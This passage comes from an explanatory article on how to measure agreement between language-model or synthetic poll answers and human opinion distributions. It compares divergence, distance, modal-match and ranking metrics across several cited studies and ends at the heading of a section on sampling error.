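One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If all other answers count as votes for democracy and the logarithms are to base 2, the model's similarity is 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia. Across all the questions, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

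Durmus and colleagues tried two ways of changing the model's answers. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a given country would respond did bring the answers closer to that country's, but sometimes by relying on a stereotype. When the model answered as a Russian, it gave a 74% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold. It gave 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose.

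These results come from a single model that is now more than three years old. The choice of measure also matters, because many of the questions have ordered answers and Jensen-Shannon distance ignores that order. Durmus and colleagues note that their method would work with other similarity measures.

### Hellinger distance, chi-square and cross-entropy

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares. One way to write it is

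H(p, q) = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ))

Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.27 for the role-model question, 0.41 for promises and 0.46 for beliefs. An option with no responses in one of the distributions adds nothing to the inner sum, which raises the distance enough to make beliefs the synthetic respondents' worst question. Shankar and colleagues report Hellinger distance alongside Jensen-Shannon divergence in their study of Asian opinion. Neither measure takes order into account, so agreement between them can't show whether order matters.

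Chi-square divergence squares the difference between the human and model shares for each answer, divides it by one of the two shares, and adds up the results. Statisticians use this kind of sum to test whether a sample could have come from a given distribution. With the human shares in the denominator, the divergence is 0.37, 0.97 and 0.78 for the three questions. This version has no upper limit, because a model can put a lot of probability on an answer that hardly anybody chose. With the model's shares in the denominator, the divergence is infinite for the role-model and beliefs questions, as is Kullback-Leibler divergence.

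Cross-entropy is common in machine learning because developers train models to minimize it. It equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the entropy of the human answers:

CE(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ = entropy(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the human answers, a perfect model doesn't score 0. It would score 1.70 bits on the role-model question and 1.91 bits on the promises question, because people are more divided about promises. The Kullback-Leibler part also makes cross-entropy infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer people chose.

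Cross-entropy can also penalize errors of the same size differently. If people split 70 to 30, models that answer 90 to 10 and 50 to 50 are both off by 20 points, but the first model's cross-entropy is 0.22 bits above the minimum and the second's is only 0.12 bits above it. Pavlovic and Poesio found that cross-entropy can also be unstable. When they sampled GPT-3.5's judgments of abusive language at two randomness settings, cross-entropy was 1.25 at one and 0.68 at the other, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.04 at both.

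According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), Rizzi and colleagues examined such measures in 2024 and found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties. They found that Manhattan distance and Euclidean distance (the root of the summed squared differences) suit yes-or-no judgments better, but warned that none of the measures they analyzed gives fair comparisons when there are more than two classes.

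Leonardelli and colleagues applied these findings in LeWiDi-2025, a competition for systems that predict human disagreement. Earlier rounds had used cross-entropy. This one used Manhattan distance for irony and language inference, and Wasserstein distance for two rating tasks, sarcasm (rated from 1 to 6) and the similarity of two questions (rated from −5 to 5).

The similarity ratings show why order matters in such a task. Only four people rated each pair of questions, so at least seven of the eleven options are empty for any pair. One pair, which asked about having seen "an alien craft" and "an alien", received ratings of −3, −1, 4 and 5. A system that predicted −2, 0, 3 and 4 would be within one step of every rating. Its total variation distance would still be 0.75, because only the 4 appears in both sets, while its Wasserstein distance would be one step on a scale ten steps long.

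The choice of measure also influenced how teams built their systems. One team trained its system to minimize Manhattan distance directly and tied for first place on irony. Leonardelli and colleagues consider the new measures more intuitive than cross-entropy, but note that Wasserstein distances from scales of different lengths aren't comparable. The best systems were 0.75 steps from the human responses on sarcasm and 0.98 on question similarity. Dividing by the length of each scale gives 0.15 for sarcasm and 0.10 for question similarity, so sarcasm then has the larger error.

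## What does a match with the most common human answer show?

Modal match is a simpler score that uses only the top answer in each distribution, whereas Wasserstein distance and the measures that ignore order use every share. A model scores 1 on a question if its most frequent answer is also the most common human answer, and 0 otherwise. The average over many questions is the proportion on which the two answers match.

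The synthetic poll's modal match on the three Trump questions is one in three, because the adults and the synthetic respondents share a top answer only on the role-model question. On promises, the adults' top answer is "not at all well" and the synthetic respondents' is "fairly well". The top answers also differ on beliefs, even though the shares for "very well" are almost identical (38% and 39%), because 61% of the synthetic respondents chose "fairly well".

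Majority-label accuracy, a closely related measure, is common in machine learning. Several annotators label each item, their most common label counts as correct, and the score is the share of the model's answers that match it. This is the same as modal match if the model answers each question once, but a model that answers many times gets partial credit when only some of its answers match. The synthetic respondents gave the adults' top answer 49% of the time on the role-model question, 3% on promises and 39% on beliefs, so their average accuracy is 30%.

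### Three centers and the errors they minimize

The mode, the median and the mean are each the best single answer under a different way of measuring error. Under 0-1 loss, the error is 0 for every person who gave that answer and 1 for everyone else. The average error is 1 minus the answer's share, so the mode minimizes it. Absolute loss, like Wasserstein distance, counts steps along the scale, and the median minimizes its average. Squared loss squares the number of steps. Its average equals the variance plus the squared gap between the guess and the mean, so the mean minimizes it.

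The promises question shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the average cost of each answer as a guess for all adults.

| Guess | 0-1 loss | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very well | 0.84 | 1.86 | 4.71 |
| Fairly well | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.99 |
| Not too well | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Not at all well | 0.60 | 1.14 | 2.56 |

"Not at all well" is the best guess under 0-1 loss, but "not too well" is the best under the other two losses. The mean, 2.86, would have a squared loss of 1.25, but it isn't one of the answer options. Modal match treats "not too well" as a complete miss, no better than "very well". That is reasonable for a question about religion, where the answers have no order, but on an ordered scale it ignores near misses.

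### What the score leaves out

Modal match also doesn't measure the size of a lead. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) point out that two options rank in the same order whether their shares are 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%. If the public splits 51 to 49, a model that always gives the more popular answer passes, although its shares are off by 49 points. A model that splits 49 to 51 fails, although its shares are off by only 2 points.

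Real surveys contain similar cases. When asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of the synthetic respondents in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) chose China. Only 42% of adults did, but that was their most common answer, so the most common synthetic and human answers match. More than half of the synthetic answers would have to change to match the public's, a larger error than on any of the three Trump questions.

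A model can even improve its modal match while its answers move further from the public's. On the beliefs question, suppose that 12% of the synthetic respondents switched from "fairly well" to "very well". "Very well" would then lead 51 to 49, and the question would count as a modal match. But the synthetic poll already had enough "very well" answers, and the switch would add no unfavorable ones, so its Wasserstein distance would rise from 0.57 to 0.69 steps. Its total variation distance would stay at 0.35.

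Close contests and weak pluralities are common enough for this to matter. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' collection of international survey questions, and found that in 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% of the responses.

### Why accuracy can reward collapse

Some studies compare simulated answers with those of individual respondents and count how often the two agree. Suppose people divide 42%, 10%, 10% and 38% over four options, and a model has no information that distinguishes one person from another. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 42% of the time. If it instead draws its answers at random from the true distribution, it agrees with a given person with probability

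0.42² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.38² ≈ 0.34

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) uses the same sum of squared shares to calculate the chance that two independent answers from one model agree. The second model reproduces the public's distribution of answers exactly, yet its accuracy is 8 points lower than that of a model that leaves out the answers of 58% of the public.

If a model's answers are unrelated to who the respondent is, its expected accuracy is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_Kq_K, where pᵢ is the share of humans who give answer i and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that are i. This is a weighted average of the human shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common human answer, so selecting or training models for this kind of accuracy encourages collapse onto that one answer.

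Information about each person's background helps, but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 60% of one and 55% of the other support a policy. The most accurate simulation predicts "support" for everyone and is right 57.5% of the time, but it reports 100% support when 42.5% of the country is opposed. Drawing answers from each group's true distribution would give the correct total, but an accuracy of only 51%.

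Models that play individual respondents can show this pattern without any training for accuracy. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) had a model choose one option for each simulated person on 964 survey questions, then added up the choices. The results tended to concentrate on a single option and matched real subgroups less well than distributions the model stated directly. The paper's explanation is that the summed choices mainly reflect the majority view and lose the differences within a group.

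### STAR: consensus and disagreement in advice

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) scored models on both the direction and the spread of human answers. Their test, STAR, covers advice instead of survey opinions. They took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and used a language model to turn them into short requests for advice. Each request presents a choice between two opposing actions. In one request, someone has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

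Three annotators checked every scenario, and 2,262 scenarios passed. Ten other annotators then chose the better of two actions in each. They answered 7% of the time that the two were about equally good, and the researchers counted such an answer as half a vote for each action. The 25 models wrote 20 short responses to each scenario and were told to recommend exactly one of the actions. Another model matched each response to an action.

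The Distributional Gap is the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model responses that favor the action showing the trait, such as the more impulsive one. With only two actions, it equals both the total variation distance and the Wasserstein distance. Directional Alignment is modal match for two options. If h is the human share and m the model's, a scenario passes when

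(h − 0.5) × (m − 0.5) > 0

which requires both shares to be on the same side of 50%. If the annotators split evenly, h − 0.5 is 0 and no model can pass, so the score makes sense only when people lean one way. Taubenfeld and colleagues use it where at least eight of the ten annotators agree.

They report Directional Alignment at three levels of consensus: eight to under nine votes out of ten (half-votes are possible), nine to under ten, and all ten. Below nine votes, even the larger models and those with unpublished weights scored only in the low to mid 80% range. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse, and at the lower levels of consensus they were often little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

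Some of these failures look like clear mistakes. All ten annotators would have told the person to wait on the Iceland trip, but Grok 4 recommended booking it. Others are more debatable. When a manager who was afraid of layoffs asked whether to admit this to an equally frightened team, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it, but 90% of the annotators disagreed. The pool of 550 annotators was mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, so their consensus may not hold elsewhere.

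On divided scenarios, the Distributional Gap was often close to 50 points. When people split evenly, this is the largest possible gap, and a model that always recommends the same action has it whichever action it picks. To measure how consistently models favored one action, Taubenfeld and colleagues used agreement, the share of responses that favor the more popular action. Where the annotators were evenly split, agreement among a single model's 20 responses averaged more than 91%. When the researchers combined one response from each of ten models, agreement never fell below 83%. A user who switched to another assistant would therefore usually get the same advice.

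Human agreement in this comparison needs a correction for chance. A panel of ten drawn from a population evenly divided between two answers splits five to five only 25% of the time. It splits six to four 41% of the time and seven to three 23% of the time, and larger majorities are rarer. The most common answer's share of the panel averages 62%, even though each answer's share of the population is 50%. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* proves for repeated answers in general that the top share in a sample is on average at least as large as the true top share.

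In the scenarios with 50% human agreement, the panel happened to split five to five. A second panel of ten from the same population would show at least 62% agreement on average. The 83% agreement among ten different models is therefore about 20 points above what ten people would show, rather than the 33 points that a comparison with 50% suggests. The collapse is still real, since a single model that divided its advice evenly would show about 59% agreement across 20 responses, far below the observed 91%.

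Chance also affects the consensus scenarios. Ten votes from an evenly divided population will produce a majority of eight or more 11% of the time. Some of the scenarios with eight votes may therefore have no real consensus, which could partly explain the weaker results there.

### RADIUS: ranking the options

Łajewska and colleagues at Amazon argue that a simulated survey should reproduce the ranking of the options as well as the share of responses each one gets. A company choosing between products may care more about which one people prefer than about the exact percentages. Their set of measures, RADIUS, therefore combines two ranking scores with total variation distance and a statistical test of whether the distributions differ.

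The first ranking score, Top Rank Match, is a version of modal match that allows for ties. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the top answer in a small sample can change from one draw to the next. RADIUS therefore resamples the human answers 1,000 times to estimate an uncertainty range for each option's share. An option counts as tied for first if its range overlaps with the top option's range, and a model passes if it chooses any of the tied options.

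This makes the score depend on the size of the survey. If 40% of people choose one answer and 35% another, the ranges overlap with 200 respondents but not with 5,000. A model whose top answer is the second one would pass with the smaller survey but fail with the larger. Łajewska and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the difference between the top options directly.

The second score measures rank agreement over all the options. It ranks the options from most to least popular among people, does the same for the model, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

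RC = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an option's two ranks and n is the number of options. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On the role-model question, people and synthetic respondents rank all four answers identically, so the result is 1. It is −0.2 for the promises question and 0.75 for the beliefs question, where the two empty options share a rank. Rank agreement is therefore high on the beliefs question, even though that question fails modal match.

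RADIUS rescales the correlation to (RC + 1) / 2, which gives 1, 0.4 and 0.88. On this scale, 0 means a reversed ranking and 0.5 means no correlation, although Łajewska and colleagues describe 0 as no correlation. In their question about limiting sugar, for example, the simulation reverses the order of the two options, and the score is 0.

Four of their examples show how the scores can diverge. The simulated respondents are copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each playing a person with a different background. Shares are percentages, listed in the order of the answer options, and rank agreement is on the 0-to-1 scale.

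| Question | Human shares | Simulated shares | Top Rank Match | Rank agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social life | 31, 47, 18, 5, 0 | 0, 92, 2, 0, 6 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Spending on big cities' problems | 16, 26, 58 | 1, 1, 98 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Limiting sugar | 57, 43 | 34, 66 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Which of two statements is closer to your view | 53, 46, 1 | 45, 54, 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

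The two questions that pass have the largest total variation distances. On the question about big cities, the simulation ranks the answers correctly but almost never gives the less popular ones, which 42% of people chose. On the last question, it misplaces only 8% of the answers but gets the most common one wrong.

Rank agreement also has weaknesses. A difference of one percentage point can change a ranking as much as a difference of 30. On the promises question, 22% of adults chose "fairly well" and 21% "not too well". Swapping those two shares would lower the correlation from −0.2 to −0.4. Rank correlation also compares the options' popularity and ignores their positions on the scale, so it doesn't give credit for near misses on ordered scales, although Łajewska and colleagues suggest it does. As with total variation distance, reordering the options doesn't change the result.

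Comparisons with a baseline that ignores what a question asks and spreads its answers in a bell shape provide the broader case for ranking scores. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, three sets of simulated people passed Top Rank Match on 67% to 77% of the questions, while the baseline passed on 45%. Yet the baseline had the lowest total variation distance, at 0.25 compared with 0.31 to 0.38 for the simulated people.

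Łajewska and colleagues conclude that ranking scores better distinguish a meaningful simulation from noise. The simulation's higher ranking scores are good evidence that the simulated people captured something about the questions that the baseline couldn't. The baseline's advantage in total variation distance is still real, because the simulated people were further from the human shares. The baseline also had higher rank agreement on a set of questions about relationships and family, at 0.71 compared with 0.49 to 0.62 for the simulated groups.

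In a second experiment, Łajewska and colleagues rebuilt a simulator by Cao and colleagues that was trained to match the answer distributions in the World Values Survey. Over 7,329 test items, training cut the average total variation distance from 0.50 to 0.26 and raised Top Rank Match from 37% to 54%. The distance fell on 82.5% of the items, but on 45.9% of those the trained model still ranked the wrong option first. The lower distance would mislead someone who needs to know the public's first choice.

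### When modal match is the better score

Readers can understand that a model matched the most popular answer on 37 of 50 questions without the explanation that a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.08 would need. Modal match also doesn't require researchers to number the options or decide where "don't know" belongs on a scale.

Modal match is most useful for questions with a strong consensus. If a model always gives the most common human answer, its total variation distance from the public is 1 minus that answer's share. Modal match does not measure this error, which is only 5 points when 95% of people agree but 60 points when the top answer has 40%.

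Modal match also suits assistants that people expect to be consistent. In the layoffs scenario, nine out of ten annotators would have advised the manager to hide the fear. An assistant that always gave this advice would have a Distributional Gap of 10 points. To reduce the gap to zero, it would have to tell one manager in ten to do the opposite, for no reason related to that manager's situation. The consistent assistant gets a full score on Directional Alignment. Taubenfeld and colleagues leave open what an assistant should do when people are divided, and they don't argue that it should draw its advice at random from the population's views.

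Even when human consensus is strong, an unreliable model can pass. An assistant that recommended waiting on the Iceland trip in 11 of its 20 responses would pass, although it would tell almost half of its users to book. Majority-label accuracy would show the difference, because this assistant would score 55% on that scenario, while one that always recommended waiting would score 100%.

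## When do the metrics disagree about which model is closer?

The table compares four imaginary models with the same public as before, which splits 42%, 10%, 10% and 38% over four answers. Here the answers form an ordered scale from "very well" (option 1) to "not at all well" (option 4), so most people are at one end or the other.

| Model | Answers (%) | Wasserstein (steps) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Modal match |
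|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: even shares | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.07 | No |
| B: always option 2 | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.76 | No |
| C: always option 1 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 0.38 | Yes |
| D: mostly the middle | 10, 40, 40, 10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.28 | No |

Model A fails modal match because its four answers tie for first place. It would pass under a rule that accepts ties.

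Whether model B or model C is closer to the human distribution depends on whether the metric accounts for the order of the options. B always chooses option 2, the median human answer, so it has the lowest Wasserstein distance possible for a model that always gives the same answer. B's answer is at most two steps from any person's answer, while C's is three steps from the 38% of people who chose option 4. Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence don't account for the distance between options. C does better on both because 42% of people gave its answer and only 10% gave B's.

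C is slightly closer than D to the public on total variation distance, at 0.58 against 0.60, because C's answers overlap with 42% of the public's and D's with 40%. D is closer on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which heavily penalizes empty options. C leaves three options empty that 58% of people chose, while D gives every option at least 10%. D's lead is much larger on Wasserstein distance, because most of its misplaced answers are only one step from where they should be.

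Only C passes modal match, yet it has the largest Wasserstein distance of the four. C would fail modal match if just 5% of the public moved from option 1 to option 4, although this would raise its total variation distance only from 0.58 to 0.63.

### Jensen-Shannon against chi-square in a security survey

Real data produce similar reversals. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, reproduce an earlier survey of 20 people who work in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks. Each model simulated the whole group ten times. The researchers scored the simulated shares using both 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence and 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

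The models looked close to the practitioners on the Jensen-Shannon score, but most of them were far off on the chi-square score, which also ranked them very differently.

The two formulas convert distance into similarity differently, so the lower scores mean little by themselves and only the rankings are comparable. For example, Model A from the table scores 0.93 on one formula and 0.64 on the other with the same answers.

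The change in ranking is informative, and the table's models show how it can arise. D scores higher than C on Jensen-Shannon, 0.72 to 0.62, but lower on chi-square, 0.31 to 0.42. Chi-square divergence here divides each squared error by the human share. D gives 40% to each of two options that only 10% of people chose, and each of those errors adds 0.3² / 0.1 = 0.9 to the divergence. Giarimpampa and colleagues also attribute their own result to models putting too much probability on rare options.

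They also describe the Jensen-Shannon comparison as relative and the chi-square comparison as absolute. These labels are misleading, because both metrics compare the same two sets of shares, and it is chi-square that weighs an error relative to the size of the human share.

With only 20 practitioners, the rare options are also the least certain part of the target. An answer that 5% of all practitioners would give has a 36% chance of getting no votes in a sample of 20. If it gets none, the chi-square divergence is infinite for any model that gives the option some probability, unless the researcher adjusts the zero. A ranking that depends on such options could easily change if 20 different people were sampled.

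### What does an average of two metrics mean?

When metrics disagree, one response is to average them. Merzlyakova and colleagues do this with Wasserstein distance (scaled from 0 to 1) and Jensen-Shannon distance in their study of gender questions.

Even with equal weights, Jensen-Shannon distance influences the composite more than Wasserstein distance does. For the four models in the table, Jensen-Shannon distances range from 0.27 to 0.87 and scaled Wasserstein distances from 0.11 to 0.48. The composite is 0.65 for B and 0.55 for C, so it ranks C closer, as Jensen-Shannon distance does. B would rank closer only if Wasserstein distance had more than 83% of the weight. In the study, Jensen-Shannon distance made up about two-thirds of the composite when models answered in free text.

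The composite is also hard to interpret. D's scaled Wasserstein distance of 0.21 means that the model misjudges the share of responses on one side of a boundary by 21 percentage points, averaged over the boundaries of the scale. Its Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.53 is the square root of an amount of information. The average of the two, 0.37, is neither kind of quantity, and another model could reach it with very different errors.

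Merzlyakova and colleagues also show that a ranking can depend on the answer format as much as on the metric. They tested three small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions, agreement ratings and free text. Mistral's model was closest to the public on multiple choice and free text but furthest from it on ratings. Google's Gemma model showed the reverse pattern.

The distances were lowest with ratings, partly because of how the study calculates the shares. The model rates its agreement with a separate statement for each option, and the researchers average the ratings and rescale them to sum to 1. If a model rated four options 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, its shares would be 35%, 26%, 22% and 17%. This distribution is fairly even, even though the model agrees twice as strongly with the first option as with the last. Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that the lower distances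 partly reflect this averaging and don't prove that the models represent opinion better.

### The reward for hedging

Fairly even shares also do well in the table. The three distances disagree about B, C and D, but all of them rank model A first, even though A would give the same shares for any question. This hedging works when people are divided, because even shares can't then be very far from the human distribution.

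The size of the reward for an even split depends on the metric. Suppose 70% of people give one answer to a yes-or-no question, and a model's output carries no information about which answer it is. If the model puts 70% on an answer picked at random, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution is 0 when that is the majority answer and 0.119 bits when it isn't, for an average of 0.059. If the model puts 50% on each answer, the divergence is always 0.030 bits, about half that average.

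Hedging has no such advantage in this case under total variation distance, where both strategies average 0.20, or under Jensen-Shannon distance, where guessing averages 0.172 and hedging 0.174. Taking the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence to get the distance therefore changes whether a model without information should hedge. Under modal match, a guess passes half of the time, while a 50-50 answer has no top option.

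With more options, hedging can also lower total variation and Wasserstein distance. A model that always answers option 1 is 1.44 steps from the divided public in the table, and one that always answers option 4 is 1.56 steps away. A model that chose between those two answers with equal probability would be 0.22 steps away, closer than model A.

Consensus has the opposite effect. If 97% of people chose option 1 and 1% chose each of the others, model A would be 1.44 steps from the public and model C only 0.06. A model's average score therefore depends partly on how many divisive questions the researcher included.

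### Why divided groups can look better represented

Hedging also affects which group a model seems to resemble. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a group's answers p from even shares u over K options is

KL(p ‖ u) = log K − entropy(p)

A model that always gives each option an equal share is therefore closest, on this measure, to the group with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly divided answers. For example, one group might split 30, 25, 25 and 20% across four options, and another 60, 20, 10 and 10%. The model's total variation distance is 0.05 from the first group and 0.35 from the second. A researcher could conclude that the model shares the first group's opinions, even though its answers don't depend on the question.

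Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found this pattern in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions covered facts such as sex, health insurance, employment and income. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the option letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

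People's answers are much more evenly split on some questions than on others. Their answers about sex split almost evenly, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The entropy of the models' answers was surprisingly similar across these questions and depended more on the model than on the question.

Much of the difference between models came from a preference for the letter "A". To remove this preference, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated each question with its options in different orders and averaged the results. After this adjustment, models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) spread their answers almost evenly across the options. On average, these answers were no closer to those of the US population, or of any state's population, than to a uniform distribution. The models seemed to best represent the groups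 whose own answers were closest to even. The researchers found the same on opinion surveys that earlier studies had used.

This changes how much weight the subgroup rankings in those earlier studies deserve. In the study by Santurkar and colleagues, ada aligned highly with every ideological group, possibly because its answers were nearly even. The census study complicates that explanation, because small models asked in the original order tended to put most of their probability on "A", and their answers became even only after the averaging.

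The result comes from older models questioned in one way. Even among those models, instruction tuning brought the ones with more than 70 billion parameters closer to the census data. Many later models have the opposite problem. Pew's synthetic respondents, for example, concentrated on a few answers and never chose others. For such models, equal shares are more useful as a baseline than as a description of their answers.

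### SimBench: a score relative to even shares

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, build this comparison into their score. SimBench combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U even shares, the basic formula is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

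A perfect match scores 100, and a model scores 0 if it is as far from the human distribution as a uniform distribution is. In the table, A scores 0, C −93, D −100 and B −200. Dividing by the baseline doesn't change the order of models on a single question, but it shows that B, C and D do worse than a uniform guess, which uses no information about the human responses.

The formula fails when people split evenly, because the denominator is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the distance between people and even shares, averaged over the whole dataset. Even shares still score 0 on average, but not on each question. If the dataset's average distance were 0.40, model A would score 25 on the divided question in the table and −80 on the question where 97% of people agree. A high score on one question may therefore mean only that the public was divided.

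Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, most models scored under 20, and ten scored below 0. Some models therefore did much better than a prediction that gives every answer an equal share, though the models tested are now several generations old and the figures don't show what current ones can do. Scores for models with and without instruction tuning may not be directly comparable, because the researchers read token probabilities from the untuned models but asked the tuned ones to state the distribution.

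A score of 40.8 means roughly that the model's distance from the human distribution is 59% of the distance between the human and uniform distributions. The score doesn't imply Hu and colleagues' further claim that the model's predictions are still closer to the uniform distribution than to the human one. Suppose people split 60-40 and a model answers 66-34. The model is 0.06 from people and the uniform distribution is 0.10 from people, so the model scores 40. Yet the model is 0.16 from the uniform distribution, much further than it is from people.

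Instruction tuning raised scores on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, which makes models better at following the instruction to simulate a group but also makes them concentrate their answers more. An overall score combines both effects, so a benchmark with more consensus questions would make instruction tuning look better.

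The choice of distance inside the ratio also matters. Suppose everybody answers "very well" and a model always answers "fairly well". The model is closer to the human answers than an even split across the four options on Wasserstein distance (1 step against 1.5), but farther on total variation distance (1 against 0.75). Comparisons of real models without instruction tuning can also depend on which distance the researcher uses. SimBench uses total variation distance throughout, so it gives no credit for near misses on its ordered scales.

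### The survey average as a baseline

Even shares are an easy baseline to beat when simulating a particular group. A harder baseline gives every group the average answer of the whole survey. Take again two equally large groups in which 60% and 55% support a policy. The survey average, 57.5%, is off by only 2.5 points for each group, while a 50-50 answer is off by 7.5 points on average. A model that misses each group by 5 points would score 33 against even shares but −100 against the survey average. Its answers are closer than an even split, but less accurate than using the survey average for both groups.

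Simulated people sometimes score worse than a program that uses no language model and draws answers from the survey's overall results. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares the two on a distance measured by political party, where lower is better. The program scored about 0.36, while simulated people with demographic backgrounds scored 0.25 with a Qwen model and 0.42 with a Gemma model. When the researchers sharpened the Qwen model's probabilities, making its top answers more likely, its distance rose to 0.40, also worse than the program's.

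A researcher who wants to replace a survey wouldn't have the survey average, because calculating it requires human answers to the same questions. A model that does worse than this average may therefore still be useful, but the group descriptions have added more error than information. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that descriptions can help only when their attributes correlate with the answers. Including a person's age won't improve the prediction if old and young people answer alike.

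### What every per-question score misses

A model could match the survey average on every question and still be wrong about how each group answered. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, and the two groups are equally large. A synthetic poll that reversed these figures would show 50% support overall, the same as the real survey. The Wasserstein distance, total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two overall distributions would all be 0.

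Scoring each party separately would expose this error, but it would not reveal whether a model misrepresents how answers to different questions are related. If half of the public supports each of two policies, the supporters of one could be the same people as the supporters of the other or entirely different people, and the shares for each question would be identical in both cases.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure how well a synthetic sample covers real respondents by comparing whole sets of answers. For each real respondent, they find the synthetic respondent with the most similar answers to 100 questions and calculate the distance between the two. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people the synthetic sample covers worst, and divide it by the same figure calculated among the real respondents.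 A ratio near 1 means the synthetic sample covers people about as well as another human sample would.

The main baseline draws each answer independently from the real distribution of answers to that question. It matches the public on every question, apart from sampling noise, but each of its simulated respondents is a random mixture of different people's answers. It scored 1.16 on the World Values Survey and 1.25 on the American National Election Studies, two surveys of US residents. All six language models did worse, scoring 1.20 to 1.28 on the first survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on the second.

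Correcting the models' shares on every question to match the real ones brought the models slightly below this baseline. A statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions did even better, at 1.04 and 1.09. Kumagae and Kaneko tested these baselines on the same people they had fitted them to, which gave the baselines an advantage over the language models. Stronger models and other settings also narrowed the gap, but no setting beat the statistical model with correlations.

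Synthetic respondents can also be too consistent. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Answers to different questions were much more strongly related among the simulated people than among real people. A researcher who used simulated people to study polarization could conclude that the public holds consistent ideologies when its opinions are mixed, even if the totals for each question were right.

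*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how the ranking of simulation methods can change when a study checks these relations. The researchers used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. They measured each person's discernment, or ability to tell true claims from false ones, by subtracting the person's average rating of the false claims from their average rating of the true ones.

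They tested the simulations on three kinds of fidelity. Marginal fidelity is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated distributions of discernment across people. Structural fidelity is how well the simulation reproduces the correlations between discernment and 12 traits, such as education, age and trust in intuition, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Individual fidelity is the correlation between people's discernment and that of their simulated counterparts.

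| Method | Marginal (lower is better) | Structural (higher is better) | Individual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five example respondents, all claims at once | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| No examples, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned model with a separate classifier | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The method with five examples had half the distributional distance of the method without examples, but it reproduced the direction of only 7 of the 12 correlations, barely more than chance. The method without examples reproduced the direction of 10. Although it made the correlations about 50% stronger than they really were, it would still be more useful for learning which people were best at telling true claims from false ones.

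The third method, which Choi and colleagues trained on answers from 74 of the respondents, did best on all three measures. But its individual correlation was 0.37, so it explained only about 14% of the differences in discernment between people. Its structural score also fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 among conservatives, although that group had 215 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.65. The study covers one survey and one training run per fine-tuned model, so the methods could rank differently elsewhere.

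## How much distance does sampling alone produce?

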